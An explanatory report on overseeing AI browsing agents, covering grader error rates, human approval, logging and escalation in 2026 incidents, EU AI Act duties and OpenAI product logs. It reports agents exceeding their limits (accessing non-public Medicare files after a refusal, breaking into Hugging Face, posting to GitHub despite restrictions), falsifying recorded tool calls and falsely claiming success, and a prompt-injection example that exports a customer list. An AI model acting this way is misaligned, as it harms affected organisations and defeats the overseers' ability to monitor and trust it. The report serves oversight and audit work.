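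A grader can agree with people on most runs and still accept many failed ones. Suppose 50 of 100 runs failed, and the grader accepts 11 of those failures (22%) and rejects 3 of the successful runs. It still agrees with people 86% of the time. For oversight, the rate of false acceptances matters more than overall agreement.

Rosset and colleagues built a grader that avoids several of these mistakes. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it receives the trace, because a model that writes and scores criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. For each criterion, it then selects the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. It checks for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the cart, in a separate pass.

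The grader also scores process and outcome separately. If the agent reaches a museum's login wall without a password and reports that it couldn't get the price, it fails on outcome but may deserve full marks for process. The two scores would help the researcher tell which museums she needs to look up herself and where the agent made a mistake.

According to the paper, the new grader wrongly accepts 1% to 8% of failed runs and agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The team refined it over 32 experiments by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so an independent test would be more convincing. Matching human agreement is also a limited standard if people tend to miss the same errors.

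Newer graders still make mistakes on harder cases. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a desktop computer. They then swapped the instructions within pairs to get recordings of competent work on the wrong task. On the 528 hardest items, the best grader had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good runs and on bad runs) of 80.9%.

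| Grader | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, inspecting the trace with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, inspecting the trace with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, receiving the whole trace at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

The average doesn't show the trade-off between missing bad runs and flagging good ones. Qwen's model would create little extra work but let through more than a third of the bad runs, while GPT-5.5 would catch most of them but send the researcher many good runs to check again. For payments, GPT-5.5 seems clearly better. All three did much better on the easier items, with balanced accuracies between 92% and 96%. The team had chosen the hard items because other models often got them wrong.

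Some developers report far better results. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), human annotators checked 480 traces that the project's grader had accepted, and rated 475 as full successes and five as partial. The developers tested their own grader on their own tasks, which may explain much of the gap. Graders' accuracy seems to depend heavily on the tasks, so the researcher would need to test a grader on traces from her own run before relying on it.

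### Errors that graders share with agents

Graders often accept the agent's account of what it did. In one run that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues describe, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and accepted the run, much as the participant in the pizza task believed the log.

Another agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but described it as in the second, and a grader that couldn't see the page agreed. In a third case, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart. The grader overlooked the same detail of the instruction as the agent and wrote that the agent had bought the cereal.

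Giving an automatic grader more evidence didn't reliably improve its precision. A grader based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 60.7% when it received neither the final screenshot nor the final accessibility tree. Its precision rose to 64.5% with the screenshot, but was 62.1% with both.

Graders accepted bad recordings in *AgentHorizon* even though the recordings come from people and contain no reasoning text, so a misleading account from the agent can't explain every reviewing mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 approved a recording in which the person completed the task but also published a changelog that nobody had asked for. The paper also describes a logo made with a pentagon instead of a triangle. The later recolouring and exporting went as requested, so the run as a whole looks successful. These errors resemble those of the people who accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

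*iOSWorld* (2026) checked whether models favour phone agents from their own developer when grading. A Gemini grader passed runs by GPT agents more often than a GPT grader did, by 3 percentage points on average. This is evidence against simple favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a grader sharing blind spots with its developer's agents, since two graders can pass the same number of runs while missing different errors.

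Code that reads an application's state can check a result without relying on the agent's account of it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model grader with the same checklist. But a check can reject correct answers that its developers didn't anticipate. The automatic rules that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues examined recognised only 55.9% of successful runs. One rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

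In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that record the meaning of each step, such as which item an agent opened, so they didn't need a model grader. These records showed that three small agents with similar success rates, between 34% and 37%, failed in different ways. UI-TARS found the right item more often than GUI-Owl (49% of tasks compared with 43%), but was less likely to finish the task after finding the item.

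For most agents, the first mistake was usually opening the wrong item's page. Many tasks included decoys that looked the same as the target in a list and differed only on their own pages. This suggests that a reviewer with limited time should first check whether the agent was on the right page. Because different agents made different mistakes, the researcher might also run the task with a second agent and check only the prices where the two disagree, although Chung and colleagues didn't test this. Their method requires specially built websites, so it can help someone choose an agent but can't check a run on real museum sites.

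### Is human oversight nominal?

Passi and Singh argue that oversight often becomes "nominal". They say real oversight requires the user to know the system's limits, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Otherwise she becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure she could not have prevented. For example, if the researcher approves a form without being shown the hidden donation, the log will still record her approval.

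Their evidence comes mostly from fieldwork in one laboratory, so it illustrates how this can happen but not how often. The Microsoft and Anthropic results support their main point, since many people approved things they should have rejected. Passi and Singh add that better agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when errors are rare. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

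One response is to ask people less often. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* argues that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last hours, and reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

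This comparison doesn't show that people are good at finding errors in plans, since a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else. Reviewing a plan is a good way for the researcher to settle whether she wants weekday or weekend prices, but she can't use it to check whether the agent then copied the right ones.

Passi and Singh would probably accept fewer reviews if the reviewers were better prepared. They want "actionable, not exhaustive" information, and reviewers with the time, training and authority to act on it. But a cue that makes one kind of error easy to see may not reveal others. In the laboratory they studied, a biologist checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. One line should rise as the other falls, so he could see at a glance if something had gone wrong early in the analysis. However, the plot could still look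 plausible if every label was off by one video frame.

Specific questions also make reviewers more consistent. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), annotators and reviewers independently answered set questions about an agent's steps, such as whether a step made progress. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.8 on every question. Reviewers who agree can still all be wrong, but asking specific questions is much better than asking someone whether a long trace "looks right".

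The case for fewer reviews seems strong for routine actions but weak for irreversible ones. The automatic check in Anthropic's experiment missed 11% of dangerous commands, and those commands run if nobody else reviews them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For the museum run, the researcher could approve each form with all of its fields in view, let code confirm that every recorded price appears on the saved page, and then compare ten randomly chosen entries with those pages herself. If four of the forty prices are wrong, the chance that her sample contains at least one of them is

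$$1 - \frac{36 \times 35 \times \cdots \times 27}{40 \times 39 \times \cdots \times 31} \approx 0.70$$

A reviewer would still have to notice an error, and she can measure how often she does. If a colleague changes a few entries before she starts, the share she finds is an estimate of her catch rate. Anthropic used the same method in its experiment when it swapped in a dangerous command. An organisation that relies on human approval could do this regularly with harmless test cases.

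## How did logging and escalation work in the incidents of 2026?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. A parliamentary hearing and a large set of government emails have since shown how the warning got from the agent's run to the prime minister's office.

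Such a warning can fail in four ways. The software may keep no record, nobody may read the record, an alarm may not reach anyone with the authority to act, or the company may tell the affected party too late. These failures need different remedies. For example, more detailed logging would not help if nobody reads the log.

### From the portal to the prime minister's office

Researchers normally use the portal for aggregated figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent also began with routine requests, then went further after the portal refused it some information. The dates below come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets these messages out in order. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

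| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 88 |
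| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

The email came 83 days after the agent opened the files, on either the American or the Australian calendar. Counting from the American date of the first event, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days because Australia was already a day ahead. OpenAI documented the incident within 54 days of the agent opening the files, and at least 29 days before the email.

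### A record that nobody read

OpenAI evidently had a trace of the run, since its September email described which kinds of file the agent had read and mentioned a small test file the agent had created on the server. The company also offered to provide supporting evidence. It said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, but that assurance depends on the trace being complete and accurate. Services Australia therefore went through its own logs, which OpenAI did not control, to check that the agent had done no more than the email described.

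Both sides had records, but neither noticed the access in June. At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

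OpenAI discovered what had happened in the June Medicare run after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, in July. That break-in led OpenAI to begin searching its old runs for similar behaviour. It isn't clear whether OpenAI was monitoring the Medicare run as it happened. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That suggests the June run had no such alarm.

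By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs (the processors that run AI models) to review around 50 petabytes of old records. That is as much data as 83 million museum runs at 600 megabytes each. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by then. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government systems. To judge that result, an outsider would need to know what share of such incidents the search would catch.

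In another case where the record went unread, OpenAI asked an unreleased model for the names of large lakes, and the model found the correct answer with code. When asked for a citation, it uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file beside its answer. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same case to October 2025, so the record probably went unread for about seven months.

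The museum spreadsheet lists each price with the address of a web page. If an agent created that page itself, a researcher who followed the link would find a matching price. She could discover the problem from a log of the agent's uploads, but not from the spreadsheet.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that staff noticed after a limited group of employees began using a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one run, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The public project it was working on had instructions for contributors to post on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model posted there despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their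 own work.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

OpenAI argues that every step in a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. Suppose the museum with the login wall refuses the agent's request for its price page, and the agent then requests forty other pages on the same site. Each request is an ordinary page load, so a check that examines one action at a time would allow all of them. A monitor with the full sequence could detect that the agent kept trying after a refusal.

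Such a monitor can also compare an action with an instruction from much earlier in the run. This is useful because OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Ordinary code can enforce some limits on a sequence without a model. If the researcher sets a total budget of £50, code can add up the purchases and stop the fifth £12 ticket. But it can't easily determine whether forty page requests are a sensible search or an attempt to get around a refusal.

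The drawback is that a pattern takes several steps to appear, and some of those steps may already have done harm, so a payment or a public post still needs its own check before it happens.

The evidence that OpenAI's monitor works is thin. The company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It had also used past failures to develop its new evaluations and safeguards, so the replay provides little evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar failures. OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

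One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The low-severity rating seems too lenient, unless it is meant to cover only what actually happened. OpenAI then restored limited access and, as of 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

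### Warning signs in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company at the time had monitors reading the reasoning text in many of its training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in the cybersecurity evaluations in which agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring.

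Some employees had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Their team fixed the security problems it had found, and the evaluations resumed.

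This is the clearest example of a warning that failed to reach people with authority, but OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether the team reported what it saw to someone who didn't pass it on, or never raised an alarm. A better reporting route would fix the first problem, while the second would require staff to recognise which observations are serious enough to report.

OpenAI has since connected its monitors to automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the activity is paused when they are unsure. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for investigating and disclosing such cases. Employees can flag an incident to senior safety and alignment leaders,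 who decide whether to investigate. Warnings can therefore reach someone with authority, although that person still works for the company.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

OpenAI also invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning text, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could use these records to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

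None of the 2026 cases clearly lacked records entirely, but this record was incomplete. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing small parts of the run, and some ended early.

To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, METR chose 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR could make this estimate only because the board was a second record of that activity.

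The investigators also couldn't fully trust what the transcripts contained. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls. The examples were small and easy to spot, and a search for subtler ones found none, but METR couldn't rule them out. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false from the start. It might have helped with the board, though, because OpenAI copied the messages only after agents had gained access that could have let them edit or delete some.

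There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to review it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR found that these AI reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Much like the graders of browsing agents, one reviewer described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive.

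OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs from May, so METR could not examine why those signs failed to reach the leaders of the July response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The investigators saw only material that OpenAI agreed to share, though it gave them many more transcripts when they pointed out gaps in the data.

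### Late notice

In the Medicare case, the clearest failure after August was late notice. Kwon said this happened because OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and because its staff treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. The staff emailed an inbox that was meant for security tips from the public and that the agency checked once a day. The agency then rated the incident as low impact, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

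OpenAI may have had a more direct way to tell the Australian government about the breach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach then.

Waiting for more facts left the vulnerable portal online for at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented the incident, and someone else could have found the same weakness. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. If a website's owner deletes server logs after 60 days, a warning on day 83 comes too late to check the company's account against them. A first notice needs to include little more than which system the agent accessed and when, so that the owner can secure it and preserve the logs.

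OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties even when it has only partial information. Kwon said the company had told the state of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours, though it isn't clear whether the 48 hours started at the access or at its discovery.

Disclosure was much faster in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and publicly disclosed its involvement the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, so the main delay was in OpenAI detecting what its own agents were doing.

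The evidence is less clear for a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring. OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company later said it hadn't considered the episode a security incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the report was late.

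In November, the Australian government accepted a recommendation to make incident reporting mandatory within a fixed time. When that period starts will matter as much as how long it is. If it starts only when a company has finished investigating, a delay like the one in the Medicare case could still be within the rules. The first internal record of an incident would be a better starting point, provided the log reliably shows when someone made it.

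## What do the law and current products provide?

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require logging and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Collecting museum prices isn't a high-risk use, so these duties won't cover the researcher's run. For most browsing, an outsider depends on what the developer chose to record and what the customer saved. The logs that organisations can download from OpenAI appear to contain the conversation with the agent but not its clicks.

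### What the AI Act requires

Under the Act, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system in its work. Four articles matter most for oversight.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it |
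| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Suppose a company uses a browsing agent to look up job applicants online and rank them, which is a high-risk use. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires that the agent be able to record events throughout its lifetime. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy, lists three purposes for these records: to help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, to help the provider monitor the system after its release, and to help the deployer monitor it in use. With such a log, the provider might notice that rankings shifted after a model update, and the company might notice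 that the agent had confused two people with the same name.

These three purposes don't include settling a dispute over a single decision. A rejected applicant might want to know which page the agent read about her, but a log could serve all three without containing that page.

The Act also leaves the contents of the log largely open. *Record-keeping*, a practical guide to the Act, explains that developers must use their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose to decide which data to record. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which Article 12 sets minimum contents, including who verified each match. Article 12 doesn't require logs to be protected against later edits, although the Act's separate cybersecurity rules may.

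*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that ordinary system logs can't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Such logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but the paper argues that many serious failures arise elsewhere, for example when nobody is sure who was supposed to check a result. At the company, a log might show that a manager approved the ranking but not whether she had seen the pages behind it. This is one interpretation of the law, and a regulator may accept less. But the paper is right about the evidence, because without a record of what the manager saw, nobody can tell whether her approval was a real check.

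Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements resemble the conditions that Passi and Singh set for real oversight.

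The Act doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, so a provider could supply every control in Article 14 and still get very little oversight. Anthropic's testers were able to refuse every dangerous command but approved most of them. Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret the word "effectively". They could, for instance, ask for results from tests with planted errors.

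None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed both dates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Developers of browsing agents replace the underlying model every few months, so an agent could lose this exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

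### When a browsing agent counts as high-risk

The classification depends mainly on a system's purpose. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. The company's agent is covered because it evaluates job applicants. The museum agent isn't, even though it has access to a saved card and could make a booking nobody wanted.

The Act's idea of risk is therefore quite different from the one behind confirmations. A confirmation protects against a harmful click, such as a payment. The recruitment agent could cause harm through its ranking without ever submitting a form or spending money, and a classifier that rates individual actions would probably rate all of its page visits as safe.

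Article 6 exempts some systems used in Annex III areas from high-risk classification because they don't pose a significant risk. The exemption can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. An agent that only downloads applicants' CVs into a folder might qualify. If it used their personal data to evaluate them, it would be profiling them, and an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

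General-purpose agents are harder to classify, since their developers don't sell them specifically for recruitment. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Lawyers may disagree about whether asking a general agent to rank applicants is such a change. If it is, the company would be responsible for logging inside a product that it didn't build and can't modify. It could meet that duty only if the developer records the required events and shares them.

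The retention duty has a similar weakness. Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control, so a company has nothing to keep if its supplier never gives it a log of the agent's actions.

### Standards and official advice

A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. But under the AI Act, if the EU recognises a "harmonised" standard, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding duty. An international standard doesn't get this status just by covering the same subject.

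The most relevant international project is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. It covers general logging capabilities and a common way to describe logged events, and developers are meant to use it alongside risk management. A shared format would make it easier for an auditor to compare two vendors' logs, but it wouldn't determine whether a particular harness has to record the researcher's approvals.

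NIST, whose cybersecurity centre wants tamper-proof logs, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026), also voluntary, advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and to require human approval at important checkpoints. For the museum run, that would mean using a fresh browser profile and getting human confirmation before any booking.

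These documents can help a security team argue for better logs, but they specify little. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026), a security vendor's guide, maps problems with OpenAI's agents to several frameworks. It places "incomplete audit trail" under the measurement part of NIST's framework and the logging controls of ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. It finds no single matching entry in a widely used list of ten security risks for language models, and calls the problem "cross-cutting". A developer who followed these references would learn that logging matters, but would still have to decide whether to store the hidden donation field.

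### What OpenAI's products record

Atlas was OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* warned organisations that Atlas produced no logs for the Compliance API, which they use to download records of their members' ChatGPT use. Atlas also sent no data to security-monitoring software or to the tools lawyers use to search company records, and an organisation's rules for storing and deleting data might not cover the agent's activity. OpenAI told customers not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data. But Atlas was on by default for Business plan customers, so employees at a small firm could have started using it before anyone there read the warning.

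OpenAI has since retired the browser that warning describes, as its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms. The notice *Atlas is scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026* gave users until that date to export their data. Recovery of data they didn't export is "not guaranteed". If a dispute over an Atlas booking arose now, the shop's own records might be the only surviving evidence.

Atlas's abilities moved to an extension for Chrome. IBTimes' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the October version can fill in forms, send messages and download files, including on sites where the user is already signed in. It works in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, and is available on every ChatGPT plan. The extension's listing in the Chrome store shows about 7 million users.

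The audit gap appears to have narrowed but not closed. In a July guide, Harmonic Security cited OpenAI's guidance for administrators and reported that the compliance logs for ChatGPT Work contain prompts and responses but omit files, actions and tool calls. Harmonic sells products that address such gaps, and it wrote the guide before the extension's upgrade. But OpenAI's help page describes the same limit for ChatGPT agent, which makes the claim more credible.

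The guide illustrates the problem with an injection. An employee asks the agent to sort support tickets and update customer records. One ticket contains hidden instructions to export the customer list and email it to an attacker, and the agent uses the employee's legitimate access to do both. The compliance log would show the employee's harmless request and the agent's reply, but no sign of the theft. The export and the email would appear in the logs of the customer database and the mail system, so Harmonic Security treats logs from such systems as mandatory. That works for a company's own software, but the researcher has no access to the museums' servers.

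Other OpenAI agents have better coverage. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes shared agents that an organisation sets up for repeated tasks, and the compliance platform provides logs of these for audits, legal searches and security monitoring. Two agents from the same company can therefore leave very different records, so a customer has to check each product separately. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, documentation for a tool that copies the logs, lists separate tables for conversation messages, custom agents and the coding agent Codex. No table name refers to browsing, though the tables could still contain browsing records.

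### Controls without a matching log

OpenAI has recently added more ways to restrict browsing than to record it. The September entries in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* include new limits on what agents can do in a browser and audit logs of changes to Codex settings, which include the browser rules. Administrators can download these logs, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. An auditor could therefore check whether the rules changed before an incident, which fills part of the gap in permission information that Wang and colleagues found in research systems. The auditor would still need another record to find out what the agent did under those rules.

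According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an administrator can block all websites except approved ones and can separately forbid uploads or downloads. A member's approval can't override these limits. However, each site rule covers a whole host rather than an individual page. If a museum's ticket shop shows prices and takes payment on the same host, the administrator can't allow the price page and block the payment page.

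Rules can also fail to apply in ways that are easy to overlook. OpenAI's software processes policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can mark a policy so that, when it matches, the software skips everything below it, including the organisation's baseline rules. A special policy for one research group could accidentally exempt the group from a general ban on uploads. The administrator can preview the result for a particular user, which seems worth doing after every change.

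Approvals in this system mostly concern access to a site. An ordinary approval can last while the agent works on one message or for the whole conversation, and members may be able to save an "Always allow" choice. Approving a site, like approving a whole application in Claude Code, doesn't determine whether the agent may buy a ticket.

OpenAI also offers automatic review of some browser actions, which administrators can switch off for particular sites. The page gives no error rates for this review and describes no log of its decisions or of the browser's actions. Microsoft's *Administer computer use* describes a simpler control that lets administrators switch computer use off for a whole environment. This prevents harm by preventing use, but it does not determine what an organisation that keeps the feature on can check afterwards.

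### Thirty days and six months

OpenAI's compliance platform keeps logs available for 30 days, according to Harmonic Security and Fivetran. Customers who want a longer record have to keep downloading them. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

These periods apply to different cases, so the shorter one doesn't show that OpenAI is breaking the Act. The high-risk duties haven't started, and most uses of ChatGPT won't be high-risk when they do. Customers also have 30 days only to collect the logs, and can keep downloaded copies for years. A company that used the agent to rank applicants after December 2027 would need a routine for saving the logs under its control.

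Thirty days is uncomfortably short for the researcher's dispute. If the agent made the booking on 5 October and the museum wrote to her on 5 November, the log would have expired the day before unless her university had downloaded it. In the Medicare case, Australia's government learned of the access after 83 days, well beyond 30 days but within six months. Even six months might not have been enough for the file that an OpenAI model uploaded in order to cite it, since staff apparently discovered the upload about seven months later.

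The exported files have some protection against later changes. OpenAI described them as "immutable" in a December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), with each file covering a set period and new data arriving within minutes. The company didn't mention a hash chain or signatures. A university that downloads the files promptly can compare its copy with any later version, but an outsider would have to trust that the university hadn't edited that copy.

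Members can't hide their conversations from these logs. In October, OpenAI let them lock individual chats with a PIN, but messages in locked chats still appear in the organisation's compliance logs. This helps investigations, but a member who assumes a locked chat is private may reveal things she wouldn't want her employer to read.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues concluded that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. A missing entry in the index may mean that a safeguard doesn't exist or only that the developer never described it. An outsider choosing a product faces the same uncertainty.

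The Index's entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent shows that disclosure can be uneven even for a well-documented product. The user can see a trace of all the agent's activity, along with its reasoning text, but the compliance logs available to the user's organisation contain far less. The user is therefore best placed to preserve the evidence, even though the user's own conduct may be in dispute. The entry also notes that the agent can sometimes proceed when the user doesn't respond to its request for feedback.

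OpenAI published results on prompt injection, but outsiders can't repeat the tests because they used internal datasets. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did the external testing that the Index found. That testing covered biological risks, so it provides no evidence about whether the agent asks before submitting a form. The Index lists the agent's compliance with existing standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT". A customer shouldn't assume it is the same, because OpenAI's general security certifications didn't extend to Atlas.

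### How a website can recognise an agent

When an organisation's own logs are incomplete, the visited site's server may have the only other record of what happened. Services Australia was able to check OpenAI's account of the Medicare access this way. But a server log is much more useful if the site can tell which visits came from an agent.

Websites usually try to tell agents from human visitors by the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser. It's weak evidence because any program can send any string. According to the Index, requests from OpenAI's agent can carry a string that looks like ordinary Chrome, so a museum that relied on it would mistake the agent for a human visitor.

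ChatGPT agent also signs every request it sends, using the HTTP Message Signatures standard. The agent's software selects parts of the request, such as the name of the site, and signs them with OpenAI's private key. It then adds three headers. One contains the signature, another lists the signed parts, and the third identifies ChatGPT as the sender. The museum's server can check the signature with OpenAI's public key. A script could copy the third header, but without the private key it couldn't produce a valid signature for a new request.

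Signed requests could provide the independent second record that the auditor lacked in the booking dispute. Suppose the harness log shows that the agent never submitted the form, but the museum has a signed request from 14:10 submitting it. The museum couldn't have forged the signature, and OpenAI can't delete the museum's copy. The auditor would have good reason to look for a fault in the harness.

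The strength of this evidence depends on what the signature covers. If it covers the site's name and the time but not the contents of the form, the museum could change "donation = no" to "donation = yes" in its copy and the signature would still be valid. The sender can prevent this by also signing a digest of the form's contents. The museum also has to save the signature and everything it covers, which standard server logs usually don't do.

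A missing signature doesn't show that a visitor was human. ChatGPT agent browses from OpenAI's computers, so the company controls every outgoing request. The Index's finding doesn't extend to the Chrome extension, which works in the user's browser with their cookies and logins. Other developers may sign nothing, and they have a reason not to, since a site that can recognise an agent can block it.

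Even with a valid signature, the museum would need OpenAI's records to connect the booking to the researcher.

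## What must be documented when a browsing agent collects data?

When a browsing agent collects data for a study, its instructions affect the results. For example, if a researcher tells it to skip museums whose websites require a login, it may produce a different average price than if she tells it to look for the price elsewhere. Someone who receives only the finished spreadsheet can't tell which instruction she gave. She therefore has to document the whole measuring instrument: the prompt, the model, the harness and any code that filters the results.

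The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues is a good test case because they published their prompts in full, so readers can work out where the results might depend on them. Its data reflect X as it was in November 2024.

### Measuring a feed with a prompt

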